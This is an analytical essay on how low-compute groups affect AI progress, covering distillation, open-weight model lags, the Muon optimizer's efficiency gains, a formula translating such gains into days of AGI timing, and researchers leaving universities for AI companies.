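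The rental price also doesn't include the full cost of buying the hardware. If an H800 cost $30,000 (a round number for illustration), DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have cost $61 million, about eleven times the quoted price of training V3. The company has not disclosed how many chips it owns. The rental price excludes wages too. If half of Olmo 3's 67 authors had worked on it for a year at $200,000 each, their pay would have been $6.7 million, more than twice the GPU bill.

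Even so, a well-equipped university could have run R1's last stage. It used 512 chips, less than half of Harvard's cluster, for about 12 days. Pretraining V3 would have taken that whole cluster three to five months, during which no one else could have used it.

Compute alone does not explain the scores. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including its base model. Apertus used 6.74 × 10^24, about 70% more, but could solve almost none of the AIME problems. It did not have the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1, and its developers had other aims. They trained it on text from 1,811 languages and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. It had the best results of any fully open model on multilingual tests. Ai2 wanted Olmo 3 to reason well and achieved this with perhaps a quarter of R1's compute, partly by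 training it on the outputs of stronger models.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The term originally referred only to training a smaller model (the student) to match the probabilities that a larger one (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders can rarely see those probabilities, so most train on the teacher's finished text instead, as the s1 team did.

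The team first collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics contests but also science olympiads, law school admission tests and the probability section of Stanford's doctoral exams. It then sent each question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and saved the model's reasoning and answer.

The s1 team needed only 1,000 of its 59,000 examples. It removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, then every question that either of two Alibaba models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these it chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring questions on which Gemini had reasoned longest. Models trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only by reasoning length or subject variety, did about 30% worse on the AIME. Training on all 59,000 was not much better than training on the chosen 1,000.

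The student then learned to reproduce Gemini's text one token at a time. For each example, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's text | question and preceding tokens)

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the token that Gemini actually wrote. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.9 adds only 0.11. Each update changes the parameters slightly so that the teacher's next step becomes less surprising.

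The last step controls how long s1 reasons when it is in use. If s1 was about to stop too early, the team suppressed the marker that ends its reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work. If s1 reasoned for too long, the team cut the reasoning off and made the model answer.

Alibaba's model had scored 26.7% on the AIME. The thousand examples raised this to 50.0%, and the extra "Waits" raised it to 56.7%, a gain of two problems in a 30-problem contest. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) criticised the team's claim that s1 gets better the longer it reasons. It found that most of the apparent trend came from cutting the reasoning short, which makes the model worse. R1, by contrast, had learned through reinforcement learning to use extra reasoning to exceed its earlier best.

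Only 53.6% of the thousand sample solutions used to train s1 were correct. Since the model still improved so much, it probably learned a way of working from them, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. The mathematical knowledge was already in Alibaba's model. That knowledge comes from pretraining, which for Olmo 3, a model with the same number of parameters, took about a million GPU-hours, some 150,000 times as many as the s1 run.

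### What gets lost in smaller models

Guo and colleagues distilled R1 as well, using 800,000 examples to train several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. The scores of the Alibaba models fall with size, but much faster on some tests than on others:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
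| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Even the smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, which has doctoral-level science questions with four possible answers each, it scores 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It loses three-quarters of R1's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A reader who looked only at MATH-500 could easily overestimate how much of R1's ability distillation preserved.

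Small models still do better with distillation, which trains them on a stronger model's outputs, than with reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. They concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

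### Three ways to catch up

According to an April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a company with about a tenth of a frontier developer's compute can invent better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. These approaches close the gap only if they help the company with less compute more than they help its rivals. If both find a method that makes training three times as efficient, the company with ten times the compute still has a tenfold advantage.

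One argument that developers with little compute invent faster is that scarcity forces them to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed a more efficient way for models to keep track of long texts, as well as the scoring method used to train R1. A developer about to spend billions on one training run may also prefer a method it already trusts. But testing ideas takes compute, and some methods save proportionally more of it in larger runs. The richest developers also pay better. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI concludes that developers with more compute probably have the advantage in invention, pointing out that Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty, produced the modern language model, the scaling laws and the first reasoning model.

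This is persuasive about companies as a group but less so about any single idea. Epoch AI concedes that a discovery made by a rich company did not necessarily require its wealth. People outside the large companies sometimes invent methods that the large companies use, but an outsider who publishes such a method also gives it to the frontier developers.

Copying can be quick. After OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, several companies built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek-R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's compute, though the o1 figure is a guess. In 2021 a small university team built RoseTTAFold, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the university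 team, so RoseTTAFold probably made little difference to what other scientists knew.

A company that copies a new model must still work out the unpublished details and then train for perhaps three months, while the leading developer continues to advance. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they cannot simply copy others' results. Frontier developers can also copy, because they read the academic literature and can examine any open-weight model, so copying does not clearly help developers with less compute more.

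Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps every developer except the leader, which has no stronger model to learn from. It also takes little data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in V3's pretraining. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax alone may have gathered 100 billion tokens that way.

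How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. On the MATH benchmark, distilled models match others that had orders of magnitude more pretraining, but on the GPQA benchmark the saving is only severalfold. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3, an Alibaba model of the same size, with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but less than tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times. A frontier developer can prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it to itself or limiting it to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

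A small group is even further behind, because frontier developers have at least thousands of times more compute. Training a model with a quarter of the compute would not make a university a frontier developer, but it can let the university study a behaviour, such as long reasoning, that it could not have produced from scratch.

### Do cheap models converge on the frontier?

The strongest reason to expect small budgets to matter more in future is that a fixed budget buys more every year. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows exponentially, with a "meek" one that spends the same amount each year. Both benefit from better chips and better methods. A model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as a power of the compute used, so the difference between the two after t years is

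ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_i g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α)

Here C₀ is the compute both start with, g_h and g_a are the yearly growth factors for hardware and methods, g_i is the extra growth from the frontier developer's rising investment, and A and α are constants. Both terms shrink towards zero, so their difference eventually does too.

Suppose better chips and methods give every developer four times as much effective compute each year, and the frontier developer also triples its spending each year while a small developer's spending stays flat. Suppose too that halving the error takes 90 times the compute, an estimate that Fogelson and colleagues use. If both developers start with an error of 1, the gap between them is widest after three and a half years, when the small developer's error is 0.48 and the frontier developer's is 0.27, a difference of 0.21. After ten years the errors are 0.12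 and 0.02, and the gap is less than half as wide.

The same numbers also support the opposite conclusion. After ten years, the meek model makes more than five times as many errors as the leader's model. If a long task fails whenever one step goes wrong, the length of task a model can complete is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so the leader's model can do tasks more than five times as long. After twenty years, the ratio is about thirty. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%. Without a limit, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Task length grows much faster than that, so the gap in task length doesn't close.

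Chess shows how both can be true. Any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer adds nothing against human players, though it still helps against another chess program.

The argument depends on better methods reaching everyone. If frontier developers keep theirs secret, models trained with little compute catch up more slowly, but they still catch up eventually if some progress is shared. We can also infer little from the argument about the next few years, when the gap may widen. It also leaves out prizes that go only to the developer of the best model, such as a contract.

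AGI is usually defined as a threshold, and a fixed budget should eventually be enough to cross it. The same applies to some dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Restricting who can buy chips would then delay the spread of these abilities but not prevent it. However, followers catching up with the leader is no reason to think the leader will reach AGI sooner.

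### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models have often matched proprietary ones in less than a year, and Epoch AI found in April 2026 that this lag had stayed roughly constant. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest publicly available models. They are further behind the better models that the leading companies have not released.

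The exact length of the delay depends on the test, because distilled models tend to do better on well-known benchmarks than on work that needs broad knowledge. It also depends on which companies publish their weights. Baidu cited DeepSeek as one reason for opening its ERNIE 4.5 model, while Alibaba and Meta have leaned towards keeping their best models closed. A policy change at one or two such companies could affect the delay more than anything a university is likely to do.

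No leading open-weight model comes from a small group. The Swiss programme behind Apertus has over 800 researchers and more than 20 million GPU-hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. The AI chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply that much computing in about half a day. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 in July and describes the project as a long-term public alternative to commercial models.

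Fully open models such as Olmo 3 and Apertus also let researchers trace odd behaviour back to the training data. This is harder with models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish weights but not training data. Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 for studying reinforcement learning because other researchers had found that rewards unrelated to the right answer could seem to work as well as real ones, perhaps because the test questions were already in the training data. Such research could make advanced AI safer without speeding up its development.

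Releasing a model's weights also creates a safety risk. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further training could remove R1's safeguards. No government can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas the US government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours.

### When a cheap copy changes the date of AGI

A published method that speeds up only a trailing developer can shorten the leader's head start without bringing the first AGI any sooner. Suppose the leader would build AGI in January 2030 and its nearest rival in October (invented dates), and the method saves the rival three months. The rival now finishes in July, and the leader's head start falls from nine months to six. If the leader would have used the lost time to make its system safer, the rival's use of the method has increased the danger.

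By this reasoning, s1, Olmo 3 and Apertus have almost certainly not changed how soon the frontier advances. Each reproduced abilities that larger developers' models already had, and the first two relied partly on stronger models. If one of them had published a training method that frontier developers lacked, it could have brought the frontier forward, because the leader would also have saved time.

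It is harder to tell whether R1 brought AGI forward. OpenAI had kept o1's method secret, and DeepSeek published a working recipe and a list of approaches that had failed, which must have saved some companies months of experiments. The leading companies probably needed it least. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, well before R1 came out. If that is true, the recipe mostly helped companies further behind, and it would have brought AGI forward only if one of them went on to overtake the leaders.

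R1 could also have sped up the leaders by frightening them. A company that sees a rival close behind may release its models sooner, test them for less time or raise more money for chips. The fall in technology shares after R1's release makes this plausible, but the leaders were already expanding very fast, so it is hard to say how much R1 changed what they did next.

Copying might also delay AGI. Frontier developers pay for research with the profits they expect from being ahead, and a cheap copy that appears within months cuts those profits. If copies erased most of the leader's advantage, investors would have less reason to fund the next training run. So far this has not stopped investment, as OpenAI's much larger compute budget for 2026 shows.

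## An outsider's idea that large developers adopted: the Muon optimizer

In October 2024 Keller Jordan, a researcher working outside the frontier developers, created Muon, an optimizer that trained small language models about a third faster. Nine months later the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it had trained with a variant of Muon. s1 and Olmo 3 reproduced abilities that larger companies already had, but Muon gave those companies a method they could use. Muon's effect on AGI depends on how much compute it saves in very large training runs and on how soon someone else would have found it.

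### What an optimizer does

After a model has processed a batch of training text, the software calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is the rate at which the model's loss (its error in predicting the text) would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns these gradients into changes to the parameters. The simplest rule moves each parameter a little way against its gradient:

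new value = old value − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Training takes far too long if the steps are too small, while steps that are too large overshoot and can make the model worse.

For nearly a decade, developers trained almost all large language models with a more elaborate rule called Adam or its variant AdamW. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and uses

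step = η × m ÷ √v

AdamW changes a parameter by nearly the full step size when its gradients keep the same sign, and by very little when the sign keeps changing. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay.

### How Muon changes the update

AdamW treats each parameter separately, but most of a model's parameters belong to matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Any change to a matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with its own strength. When Jordan looked at the changes that ordinary optimizers make, he saw that a few directions had nearly all the strength. Muon gives every direction about the same strength:

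M ← μM + G

W ← W − η UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

Here W is a matrix of parameters, G is the matrix of their gradients, and M is a running total of recent gradients. The constant μ, usually 0.95, controls how slowly old gradients fade from M. U and V contain the directions in M, and Σ contains their strengths. Leaving out Σ sets all the strengths to one.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. It first scales M so that no strength exceeds one. Then, five times over, it replaces each strength x with

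3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

If M has two directions, with strengths of 10 and 0.1, scaling turns these into 1 and 0.01. Over five rounds, the weaker one goes to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70. The stronger one also ends at 0.70, which removes the hundredfold difference between them. Jordan found that training works just as well when the strengths end up anywhere between about 0.7 and 1.3, so five rounds are enough.

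Nobody has fully explained why this helps. Jordan guessed that the weak directions contain rare but important information that the strong ones would otherwise overwhelm.

Muon adds little arithmetic. As a share of the total, the addition is at most the number of rounds times the width of the model, divided by the number of tokens in a batch. For Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, this is 5 × 16,384 ÷ 16 million, or 0.5%. The actual overhead is higher because, as *Dion* (2025) points out, the existing software for running Muon on many chips makes some of them repeat the same work. But Muon saves memory, because it needs one running average where AdamW needs two. Developers still use AdamW for a model's input and output layers.

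### From a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Jordan tested Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Switching from AdamW to Muon increased training speed by 35%, according to PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used software for building neural networks. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claim in their code repository, *Muon*, that the optimizer increases what a model learns from each token by more than 30%.

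In a larger test, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight H100s took ten hours with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW. The Muon run used 80 GPU-hours, which would cost $160 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. The whole project cost more, but a well-equipped university group could have paid for it. Yuchen Jin, one of Jordan's six co-authors, supplied most of the computing time.

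The contest made the result unusually easy to trust. Researchers who propose a new optimizer often compare it with a badly tuned AdamW, which makes their method look better. In the speedrun, anyone who could tune AdamW well enough to match Muon could have taken the record by switching back. Seven people set the next 12 records, all with Muon.

Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters, or whether anyone could run it efficiently on a large cluster. Moonshot supplied much of the answer in February 2025. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that the original version lost its advantage as they trained larger models on more text, because some parameters grew too large. They fixed this by adding weight decay, as in AdamW. They also noticed that Muon took steps of different sizes for matrices of different shapes,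 and corrected this with a scaling factor:

W ← W − η (0.2 √max(A, B) × UVᵀ + λW)

A and B are the numbers of rows and columns in the matrix, and λ sets the amount of weight decay. Without the correction, the typical change to a parameter is η ÷ √max(A, B). If the longer side of the matrix is 4,096, that is η ÷ 64. The correction multiplies the change by 0.2 × √max(A, B), or 0.2 × 64 in this example. The typical change is then 0.2η for a matrix of any shape, about what AdamW would produce, so developers can keep the learning rate they have already tuned for AdamW.

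Liu and colleagues estimated that, with these changes, Muon needed 52% of AdamW's training compute. They used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and published their code. Kimi K2 followed in July 2025.

Other developers have since adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek's V4. PyTorch now includes Muon as a standard option, with a choice between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's, and NVIDIA's software for very large training runs now supports optimizers of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually disclose which optimizer they use. The best-documented large users are therefore Chinese companies some months behind the frontier, though the leaders could use Muon too, since the method is published.

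### How much compute Muon saves

Independent tests have mostly found smaller gains than Moonshot reported. The most thorough, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford, 2025), compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no change helped, then worked out which settings needed retuning for larger models. They measured speed by the number of training tokens needed to reach a given loss. For example, if AdamW needs 11 billion tokens to reach the loss that Muon reaches with 10 billion, Muon is 1.1 times as fast.

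No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The largest gains came in the smallest models, and at 1.2 billion parameters Muon was only about 1.1 times as fast. Models of that size averaged 67.0% on standard benchmarks when trained with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. Extending the trend to 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

Earlier claims of speedups were larger partly because they relied on weak comparisons. Many papers on new optimizers had copied AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could make a small model train twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than AdamW could therefore seem to double training speed when tested against the old recipe.

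The prediction for larger models is weaker evidence. It comes from 16 training runs, all on models at least several times smaller than 7 billion parameters, and later experiments contradict it. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA, on as many as 3 trillion tokens. Muon and another optimizer, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW, and a modified SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon. The advantage was clearest with very large batches, of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse and the others did not. Developers with many thousands of chips want large batches because they keep every chip busy at each step. Muon might therefore save a frontier developer a good deal of time even if it saves a university little compute.

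Other results vary. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW in tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters. The figures in *NorMuon*, which proposes an improved version, imply a gain of roughly 10% for the original at 1.1 billion parameters. A second paper titled *Muon* (2025) agrees with Moonshot that the method halves the compute, and finds that the saving grows slightly with model size. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, did much better than the rest at 720 million parameters. Wen and colleagues attribute this disagreement largely to smaller batches and less thorough tuning.

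A gain of 10 to 20% over a well-tuned AdamW fits most of this evidence, with more for developers that use very large batches. The doubling Moonshot reported is possible, but careful tests outside the company do not support it. Moonshot, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek all chose Muon for expensive runs, which suggests that the gain does not vanish at scale, although their choices are weak evidence of its size. On a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which cost $5.58 million, a 10% gain would save about $500,000 and a doubling $2.8 million, both far more than Jordan's costs.

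### How often small groups can find such methods

Few new optimizers catch on. Wen and colleagues list ten, including Muon, whose inventors claimed they were 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. In September 2025, the only notable case of adoption they could name was Kimi K2's use of Muon. A group that starts work on a new optimizer will therefore probably not see it adopted.

Optimizers are only one kind of improvement, though. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations that Meta or DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development, and he wanted to know whether such limits would also stop people from inventing better methods. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments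 and recorded the hardware.

About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Those that needed little compute include the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The experiments in the original 2017 paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. Barnett rates an H100 at about 1,000 teraFLOP per second, so one H100 could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours. Epoch AI's figure, which is for low-precision arithmetic, is roughly twice as high.

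These figures understate the compute that invention requires, because they exclude failed experiments, which published papers leave out, and later work to check that a method still helps in large models. The compute behind a typical innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett's trend implies that by 2028 the typical project will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, roughly the size of Harvard's cluster. An innovation that needed little compute didn't necessarily come from outsiders, since the inventors of the Transformer were at Google.

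Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) seem to reach a more discouraging conclusion for small groups in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which examines where the improvements in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from. If an old method needs compute C to reach a certain result and a new one needs only C ÷ f(C), then f(C) is the efficiency gain. The gain is scale-dependent if f changes with C and scale-independent if it doesn't.

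Most of the improvements tested were small and appeared not to depend on scale, but the Transformer's gain was large and appeared to grow with scale. Compared with the LSTM, the design that preceded it, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for an early version of the Transformer. Finding a better way to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text added a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else added a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold.

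Since the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. The two scale-dependent gains come to 1,309 before rounding, so their share is

ln 1,309 ÷ ln 3,360 = 88%

The exact figure is uncertain. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to training runs many thousands of times larger, so a small error in the slope of a trend would change the answer a lot. They also assumed that developers had divided their budgets according to the published advice of the time, which is unclear for many models. But the two largest gains still made up most of the total when they varied the slopes.

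This is compatible with Barnett's result, because he measured the cost of developing an idea, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured the benefit of using it. The Transformer was cheap to develop but became far more valuable as companies trained larger models. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half of them could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

A small group can therefore have a very valuable idea and be unable to tell. An innovation that cuts a frontier model's compute by a factor of thousands may cut it only a few-fold in a model that fits on four GPUs, and one that looks useless in the small model might still work at scale. An innovation's advantage can also shrink as models grow. Wen and colleagues saw this with Muon, although Gundlach and colleagues found in their small experiments that Adam's advantage over an older optimizer did not depend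 on scale. In either case, someone with far more compute has to run the decisive test. Moonshot ran that test for Muon, and had to repair the method before it worked.

Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow the discovery of new methods much, while Gundlach and colleagues expect caps to slow the growth in efficiency. Both could happen, because researchers under a cap would still have ideas, but those ideas would save less compute when applied to smaller training runs.

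### What a gain is worth in days

To turn an efficiency gain into a change of date, it helps to combine chips and methods into one quantity, effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a developer's effective compute is E₀ today and grows by a factor of G each year. After t years it is E₀ × Gᵗ. A capability that requires an amount E* then arrives after

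t = ln(E* ÷ E₀) ÷ ln G

A new method with gain g raises today's effective compute to gE₀. Replacing E₀ with gE₀ and subtracting the new arrival time from the old one gives

time saved = ln g ÷ ln G years

The distance to the capability cancels out, so the time saved is the same whether the capability is two years away or ten. If compute grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient each year, G is 12. A 10% gain in efficiency then saves 0.095 ÷ 2.485 = 0.038 years, or 14 days, and doubling efficiency saves 102 days.

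*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent growth figures. The total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Estimates of progress in methods range from a factor of 2.5 or 3 a year for pretraining at the frontier to 3.5 or even 10 for the whole process of building a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines results from 38 benchmarks into one scale, also found faster progress in methods than earlier work had, though the results are broadly consistent.

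| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | G | 10% gain | 35% gain | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 12 | 14 days | 44 days | 102 days |
| 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 8.3 | 16 days | 52 days | 120 days |
| 3.3 times | 3 times | 9.9 | 15 days | 48 days | 110 days |
| 3.3 times | 3.5 times | 11.6 | 14 days | 45 days | 103 days |
| 3.3 times | 10 times | 33 | 10 days | 31 days | 72 days |

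The choice of G matters less than the size of the gain. Muon would be worth 96 days with G = 12 if Moonshot's figure of 52% held at the frontier, but nothing if the Stanford extrapolation were right. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast during 2026, which suggests that G may now be near or above the top of this range. Each gain would then be worth fewer days.

A 10% gain is also a small part of the progress already included in G. Tripling efficiency in a year takes the equivalent of eleven or twelve 10% gains, or about one a month. A tenfold increase in a year takes about 24.

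### Why the direct effect can disappear

The formula compares a world with the method to one in which nobody ever finds it. If someone else would have found the method before the capability arrived, the arrival date does not change.

Suppose a developer using Muon will reach AGI on 1 January 2030, but would have reached it on 15 January if nobody had ever invented the method. If another team would have invented Muon in 2027 without Jordan, the developer would still have had the same chips and method by the end of 2029, and AGI would still have arrived on 1 January. Jordan's head start would have improved models only between 2024 and 2027. His work brings AGI forward by the full 14 days only if nobody else would have invented Muon by 15 January 2030. In practice, a developer needs the method before its final training run begins, so another team would have to invent it some months earlier for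 AGI to arrive on the same date.

Others would probably have found Muon or something equally useful. Google researchers and a colleague published a related optimizer, Shampoo, in 2018, and Khona and colleagues show that turning off Shampoo's running averages makes its update identical to Muon's. Other researchers had tried evening out the directions of an update in 2015 and 2022. Liu and colleagues say someone else was adding weight decay to Muon at the same time they were.

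The history also suggests that others might have taken a while to rediscover the idea. The 2022 method did worse than a well-tuned older optimizer, and few people noticed it. Developers kept using AdamW even though training already cost many millions of dollars. Jordan contributed a faster calculation and a test that convinced people.

But a developer without Muon could have replaced AdamW with another optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that SOAP and Kron improved on AdamW about as much as Muon did, and by more when the model was trained on a lot of text for its size. At 1.2 billion parameters, even NAdamW, a small modification of AdamW from 2016, was about as good as Muon. Muon's effect on timing therefore depends on its advantage over the best available alternative, which may be only a few per cent. SOAP uses more memory and was unstable with large batches until Khona and colleagues modified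 it, so Muon probably did make it easier to move away from AdamW. Even so, its direct effect on the date of AGI is likely to be a few days at most, and quite possibly zero.

### What the formula omits

A temporary saving can have lasting effects that the formula leaves out. A developer that spends less on one training run can spend the savings on more chips or experiments, and it keeps what it learns from them after its rivals have caught up. Better models can also help researchers find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this feedback would make AI progress accelerate without additional staff or chips if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, though it has been rising. A small head start should gradually fade if the effect stays below the threshold,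 but would grow if the effect rises above it.

The formula can also overstate the effect. Muon reduces the compute needed for pretraining, but developers spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, where its benefits are less clear. If pretraining accounted for half of the compute behind a capability, halving pretraining compute would cut the total by only a quarter. Adoption also takes time, and a new method doesn't help training runs already under way. If a developer is short of training text or researchers, saving compute may not help much.

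G could also change, and its two parts are not independent. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that methods improve by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small training runs, compared with 2.5 at the frontier. If a shortage of electricity or a government cap stopped companies from expanding, efficiency would probably grow more slowly too. If G fell to 2, a 10% gain would equal 50 days of progress, and a doubling would equal a year. The same idea from a small group would then affect timing much more than it does now, provided it still worked at the smaller scale.

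None of this makes AGI safer by itself. Muon cuts costs for careful and careless developers alike, and any days it saves them leave safety researchers with less time before AGI. It may also help those researchers a little, because the tests found its largest gains in small models. A university group that trains models with 100 million parameters could run about a third more experiments on the same four GPUs.

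## Talent: researchers moving from universities to AI companies

Keller Jordan joined OpenAI within months of publishing his method, Muon, which every developer could use even though he now worked for only one of them. Many researchers have moved from universities to companies over the past two decades, including some very prominent ones in 2026. Whether such a move gives someone more influence over AGI depends on what they could have done outside the company and on who would otherwise have taken the job.

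### How many people are leaving

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched the papers of 42,000 American AI researchers to payroll records at the US Census Bureau. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Among academics under 40, 4.4% left for industry in 2010 and 6.6% in 2021. If the 2021 rate held for ten years, about half of them would leave (1 − 0.934^10 = 49%). About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

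Many of the researchers who left were not professors. The data include anyone who has published a paper and whose main job is at a university. That covers many doctoral students, who have to look for another job when they graduate anyway.

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has recently fallen. Stanford HAI counts 442 people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 and took jobs in industry, academia or government. Of these, 65% (288) went into industry, down from 77% in 2022. The number entering academia rose from 79 to 145, which HAI takes as evidence against a "brain drain", though some of those academic jobs are presumably temporary. In computing as a whole, industry's share of new American PhDs has barely changed, from 60.4% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2025, according to *Doctoral Programs* by the Computing Research Association, which surveys North American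 computing departments every year.

Few computing professors left for companies in 2025. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 7.5% of the faculty who left that year went to industry, while 39% retired and 38% moved to another academic post. The median department lost two people. If the average was also about two, only about 16 people left 109 departments for industry. The proportion is probably higher in AI than in the rest of computing. Departments also had trouble replacing people, and posts most often went unfilled because candidates turned them down. The survey does not record where those candidates went.

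The survey came before the departures of 2026. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026 (张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information). Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July. Anthropic hired Jelani Nelson, who led Berkeley's computer science division. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*).

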